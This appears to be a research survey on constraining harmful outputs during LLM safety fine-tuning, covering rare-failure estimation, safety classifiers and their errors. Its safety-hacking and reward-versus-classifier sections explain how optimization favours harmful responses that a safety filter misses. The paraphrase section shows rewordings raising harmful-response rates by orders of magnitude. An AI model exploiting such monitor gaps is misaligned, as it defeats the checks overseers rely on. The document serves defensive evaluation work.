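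| Qwen 3.5 9B, AG News | 54.6% / 67.2% / 53.6% | 85.5% / 90.3% / 90.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, GSM8K | 54.6% / 68.1% / 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 78.6% / 91.0% / 77.6% | 83.0% / 99.5% / 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AG News | 78.6% / 91.5% / 78.5% | 85.0% / 98.0% / 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 78.6% / 89.4% / 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

In all nine cases, the constrained model was about as harmful as it had been before task training. For the smaller Qwen model trained on SST-2, raising the proportion of harmful training data from 5 to 50 percent increased the share of harmful outputs only from 31.1 to 34.0 percent with the constraints, compared with an increase from 42.5 to 54.6 percent with ordinary training.

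Accuracy fell most in mathematics, where the smaller Qwen model reached 26.7 percent instead of 63.3. Among other defenses tested on the same task, SafeGrad, which adjusts the task gradient where it conflicts with a safety gradient, reached 54.2 percent accuracy but gave harmful responses 49.5 percent of the time. SafeLoRA, which edits the weights after training, gave harmful responses 35.8 percent of the time but reached only 13.5 percent accuracy. Each step of the constrained method took about twice as long as an ordinary step (282 milliseconds compared with 137) because it needs an extra pass over safety examples.

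Limiting how much safety degrades can't repair a model that was already unsafe. The original Llama model gave harmful responses to 55.3 percent of the test prompts. The initial safety training raised that rate to 78.6 percent, and the constraint kept it near that level during task training.

The fixed safety dataset is also an imperfect stand-in for safe behavior. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from models that had received the safety training of Antibody, another defense, the smaller Qwen model's harmful share rose from 20.4 percent to between 34.7 and 37.8 percent after constrained training, depending on the task. The larger model's share rose from 22.4 to 44.4 percent with SST-2. The constraint protects the probability of stored responses, and a model can keep those probable while its own responses to other prompts become more harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab note that they hadn't retuned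 the limits for these models, and they suggest constraining scores of the model's own responses in future work.

The permitted share α had little effect. As it rose from 1 to 20 percent on the smaller Qwen model with SST-2, the harmful share stayed between 30.0 and 32.0 percent with no clear trend. The 90th percentile of the harm scores rose slightly, from 0.704 to 0.730. A developer therefore can't treat α as the finished model's expected rate of unsafe responses.

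### What each method limits

None of the three methods limits the expected cost on each prompt.

| Method | What it measures | Where the hinge applies | Weight on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | cost of the model's own responses | each response | rises to a cap |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | cost of the model's own responses | batch average | fixed at 20 |
| Chance constraint | lost probability of stored safe responses | each stored example, then a limit on the average | recomputed at every step |

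RePO is stricter than a per-prompt limit, because safe responses can't offset an unsafe response to the same prompt. Certifiable Safe RLHF is looser than a per-prompt limit, because safe responses can offset unsafe ones anywhere in the batch. The chance constraint treats examples separately, but it compares the model only with an earlier version of itself.

These differences make the published scores a poor guide to which optimization method works best. Neither these three studies nor those with a multiplier for each example test exact penalties, cutting planes, sampled constraints and per-prompt multipliers all on the same language model. Pandit and colleagues change the penalty while keeping the cost model fixed, but both versions limit only an average.

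Entesari and Fazlyab compare their gradient correction with a single adjustable multiplier for enforcing the same constraint on the smaller Qwen model. The correction gave fewer harmful responses on GSM8K (30.3 percent compared with 38.0) and AG News (32.4 compared with 34.6), and slightly more on SST-2 (31.7 compared with 31.1). Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. Only the GSM8K gap is large, and the rate of harmful responses on that task varied by about 5 points between runs in the main experiment. The multiplier avoids the extra pass over safety examples, so training takes about as long as with an ordinary penalty.

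## What the measurements show about the hardest prompts

Hounie and colleagues held out 600 harmful prompts for testing. Their model with per-prompt limits refused 99.8 percent of them, and the model with the strictest average limit refused all of them. These scores can't show which model is safer, and they are weak evidence about prompts that are rare or chosen to be difficult.

### What 600 prompts can establish

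If a model fails on none of 600 random prompts, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a model with that rate would still get a perfect score 5 percent of the time. With one failure, the upper limit is 0.8 percent. If both models truly failed on one prompt in 1,200, the two tests together would produce exactly one failure 37 percent of the time. A test that can tell a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent four times in five needs about 23,000 prompts per model.

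The limits are looser within each category of harm. The test set has 200 prompts from each of three categories, so a category with no observed failures could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent.

A test with one response per prompt also can't show how failures are spread over prompts. Suppose one model always answers harmfully on 0.5 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while another answers every prompt harmfully 0.5 percent of the time. Both are equally likely to pass, but under a limit of 0.01 on each prompt's expected cost, the second model meets every constraint and the first breaks some of them as badly as possible. The scoring rule adds uncertainty because it counts a response that opens with "I cannot" as a refusal, even if the response then complies.

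### Harmful responses that appear once in thousands

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior goes undetected when each query is tested with a single response. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. For each query, they generated one greedy response, by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled 10,000 others. A trained judge scored every response.

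| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63 percent of queries would have at least one flagged response even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests that the judge's error rate is lower, at most about two in 100,000. If the judge errs equally often on both models, false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent.

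These results are consistent with the models meeting a per-prompt limit. A prompt that produces one harmful response in 10,000 has an expected cost of about 0.0001, far below a limit of 0.01. But a developer would need tens of thousands of responses to each prompt to check a limit as strict as 0.0001.

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more common, then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose one harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered model. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be that response, each with a weight of 1/2,000,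 so the estimate is 100/(500 · 2,000) = 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would probably include none. In their tests, the estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

The method fails when the altered model produces different failures from the original. A failure that the altered model rarely writes either gets an enormous weight or doesn't appear at all, which makes the estimate unreliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage, and *Estimating Tail Risks* mixes the two models to reduce it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original and keep moving the sampling budget toward partial responses whose internal activations suggest a coming failure.

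### Extrapolating back from an amplified model

A developer who has just fine-tuned a model for safety has the weights from before and after. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the two. If M is the earlier model and N the later one, they define a family of models by

log p_α = log p_M + α·(log p_M − log p_N) + constant

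for each next token. Setting α = −1 gives N and α = 0 gives M, while positive values undo the safety training and continue past its starting point. They choose an α at which failures are common, draw about a thousand responses and count the failures. The token probabilities of those failures also reveal how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, which gives a straight line back to the fine-tuned model.

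In their illustration, 124 of 1,024 responses (0.121) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope there were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.121 · e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the failure rate measured by direct sampling, at rates down to a few in 100,000. A failure here was a piece of insecure code, such as a comparison of secret tokens whose running time leaks information. When failures took several forms, reweighting the same samples sometimes gave badly wrong estimates. For the fine-tuned model on one programming task, the amplified samples contained none of the real failing programs, and the reweighted estimate was too low by a factor of 77. Extrapolation was only 31 percent too high in that case, but it was too high by a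 factor of five for the earlier model on the same task and too low by a factor of eight on another task. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short programs, so it's unclear how well extrapolation would work for long harmful answers in ordinary prose.

### Noise in the apparent worst case

All these methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. A developer who wants to find the worst prompt has to compare many estimates, and the highest estimate is usually too high.

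Suppose N prompts have the same true expected cost, and the developer estimates each from K responses whose costs have standard deviation σ. If the errors are roughly normal, chance alone lifts the highest estimate by about

σ·√(2·ln N / K).

For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5σ on the average. The exact average is closer to 1.4σ.

Harmful-or-harmless scores have a longer tail. If a policy complies with each of 10,000 harmful prompts 10 percent of the time, and eight responses are sampled per prompt, about four prompts will show five or more harmful responses, an apparent rate of at least 62.5 percent. A prompt with a true rate of 50 percent would reach that level only 36 percent of the time. A penalty on the worst prompt, or a cutting-plane method that adds the worst prompt to its list, would then direct much of the training at prompts no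 harder than the rest. The training would also seem to work, because fresh responses to the selected prompts would show a rate of about 10 percent whether or not the model had changed.

Drawing new responses before training shows which prompts are hard and which only looked hard by chance. About 50 of the ordinary prompts produce four or more harmful responses out of eight. Drawing 100 new responses to each takes 5,000 samples, compared with 80,000 in the first round, and easily distinguishes a harmful-response rate of 10 percent from one of 50 percent. But the hard prompt has a 36 percent chance of producing fewer than four harmful responses in the first round and being missed, so the developer also needs to draw more responses per prompt in that round or lower the threshold for the second.

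Hounie and colleagues' refusal constraints avoid this noise, but their tail statistic still depends on which prompts are in the test. The worst 5 percent of 600 prompts is 30 prompts, too few to represent a type of request that occurs once in 10,000.

### False alarms and misses of the cost model

Sampling fresh responses doesn't correct a cost model that makes the same mistake every time. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a refusal that describes social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal 0.70, apparently because of its alarming words. Their own cost model, which agrees with human judgments about 92 percent of the time, still scored it 0.35, which would count as a violation under a limit of 0.1.

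A search for high costs collects the classifier's false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 95 percent of harmful responses and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million responses, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of the flagged responses are harmless. Training on the flagged responses would mainly teach the policy to avoid certain words.

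Optimization for reward, by contrast, favors harmful responses that the classifier misses, because these can receive the reward for a full answer without any penalty. Pandit and colleagues warn that a cost model that relies on keywords can pass harmful text that does not contain those keywords.

### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes these misses in a simple setting. A model generates N responses to a prompt, a safety filter removes those it flags as unsafe, and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one that remains. Safety hacking occurs when the selected response is unsafe despite having passed the filter.

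For any reward threshold t, let a be the probability that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let u be the same probability for an unsafe response. If none of the N responses belongs to the safe group and at least one belongs to the unsafe group, the procedure must choose an unsafe response. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

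This lower bound is 63 percent for N = 100 and 99 percent for N = 500 if no safe response scores above t but 1 percent of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. More generally, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if the threshold t can rise with N so that N·a shrinks to zero while N·u grows without limit.

Accuracy on average does not prevent unsafe choices. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses, one of them unsafe with probability ε, in which the typical errors of both models are proportional to √ε. Yet with ε = 0.001, drawing about 3,000 samples makes an unsafe choice 95 percent likely. The result depends on the upper tail of the reward scores. In their simulation, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3 percent with one sample to 99.96 percent with 8,192 when reward errors were larger for unsafe responses. When the errors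 were equally large for safe and unsafe responses, the share fell to zero by 32 samples.

The effect on real language models was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and judged their safety with the HarmBench classifier. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, unsafe choices rose from 9.1 percent for N = 1 to 13.4 percent for N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, they fell to 6.8 percent on the same responses. In both cases, only 1.6 percent of choices were unsafe because no safe candidate was available. The difference came from how often an unsafe response outscored the best safe one, which was 11.7 percent of the time with the Safe RLHF model and 5.3 percent with Skywork.

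With a second filter, ShieldGemma, the rise was smaller, from 12.1 to 14.8 percent. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so some of these "unsafe" choices may be harmless. The comparison between reward models is more convincing than the absolute rates because the candidates and labels were the same for each model.

### From choosing responses to fine-tuning

One of the theorems covers any policy that gives only responses the filter accepts, however the developer obtained it. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those the filter accepts from the reference model. Let C be the average, over the new policy's responses, of how many times more probable the policy has made them than this filtered reference. The policy's share of unsafe responses then differs from κ by at most

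√( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) ).

With κ = 1 percent and C = 2, the share can reach 11 percent. A filter that lets through a hundred times fewer unsafe responses lowers that maximum only to about 1 percent. Keeping the model close to the reference limits how much training can amplify the filter's mistakes but does not remove them.

Fine-tuned models fit the theorem imperfectly. Ordinary training doesn't bring the probability of rejected responses to zero, and the usual KL penalty doesn't control C well. Raising a response's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 100 produces a KL divergence of only 0.06 but raises C to about 11.

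The formula for the best free policy shows the same danger. Suppose the reference model nearly always refuses a certain request, but once in 100,000 times gives a harmful answer that the classifier scores as harmless, like the refusal. If the answer's reward is 1 higher than the refusal's and β is 0.1, training multiplies the answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy gives it 18 percent of the time. The classifier measures no harm on this prompt before or after training, so the prompt's multiplier stays at zero, and neither a stricter limit nor a heavier penalty would help. With β = 1, the policy would give the answer only about three times in 100,000.

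The theory of Wachi and colleagues does not cover search that adapts to earlier scores, and fine-tuning adapts at every step because each update changes which responses the model writes next. They suspect that adaptive methods amplify misses more strongly, but they have not shown it. A developer can check for this amplification by having people label the tuned model's responses that combine high reward with low cost. The supervised method of Hounie and colleagues avoids the problem during training because no classifier scores the responses, but wrong labels on prompts can still do harm.

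### Prompts from another distribution

A constraint on "almost every prompt" is defined relative to the training distribution, and someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. If a policy breaks its limit on one in 10,000 prompts from the distribution, a random user will seldom notice, but a user who knows a wording that works can use it to get a harmful answer every day.

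Even harmless-looking changes of wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without any attempt to trick the target. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases had these effects:

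| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 estimates may be high partly by chance, so Angell and colleagues also sampled directly from the original models on the paraphrases with the highest estimates. Harmful responses did appear after fewer samples. Under a limit of 0.01, all three models would be well below the limit on the original wording and far above it on the paraphrase. Prompts therefore lack the continuity of locations on a map, since rewording a prompt can sharply change how likely a model is to respond harmfully.

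None of these models were trained with per-prompt constraints, so the experiment can't show whether such training would make responses more consistent across wordings. Hounie and colleagues tested on one other collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, but they don't report results on jailbreaks or paraphrases. In Han's experiments with group averages, attacks unseen in training raised harm above its limit.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

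In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behavior. They measure this probability, p, for each test prompt. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values of −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Under this fit, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

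Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.01 percent and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 percent, so −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has p = 10 percent and the worst in 100,000 has p = 32 percent. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore indicate a risk of serious failure even if none of them has p above 1 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested this on generated queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. Most of these forecasts were for the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which is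 quicker to compute than the probability of any harmful response.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases. They predicted how likely the riskiest of the remaining paraphrases was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so many of the remaining ones were probably rewordings of requests they had used to make the forecast.

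*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that even searching over prompts with importance sampling often finds none that trigger the rarest behaviors, which gives an estimated probability of zero. A developer could mistake that zero for safety, as could happen when an oracle that looks for violated constraints misses a region of prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt. Per-prompt training could also weaken the forecast even without an attacker, because it lowers the risk on the kinds of prompt in the training set but may not change the risk on other kinds. Suppose that after training, 99.99 percent of prompts have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, while the remaining 0.01 percent belong to an unfamiliar type with a chance of one half. A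 test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of including none of that type. The line through the test's ten highest values would then describe only prompts that training had made safe.
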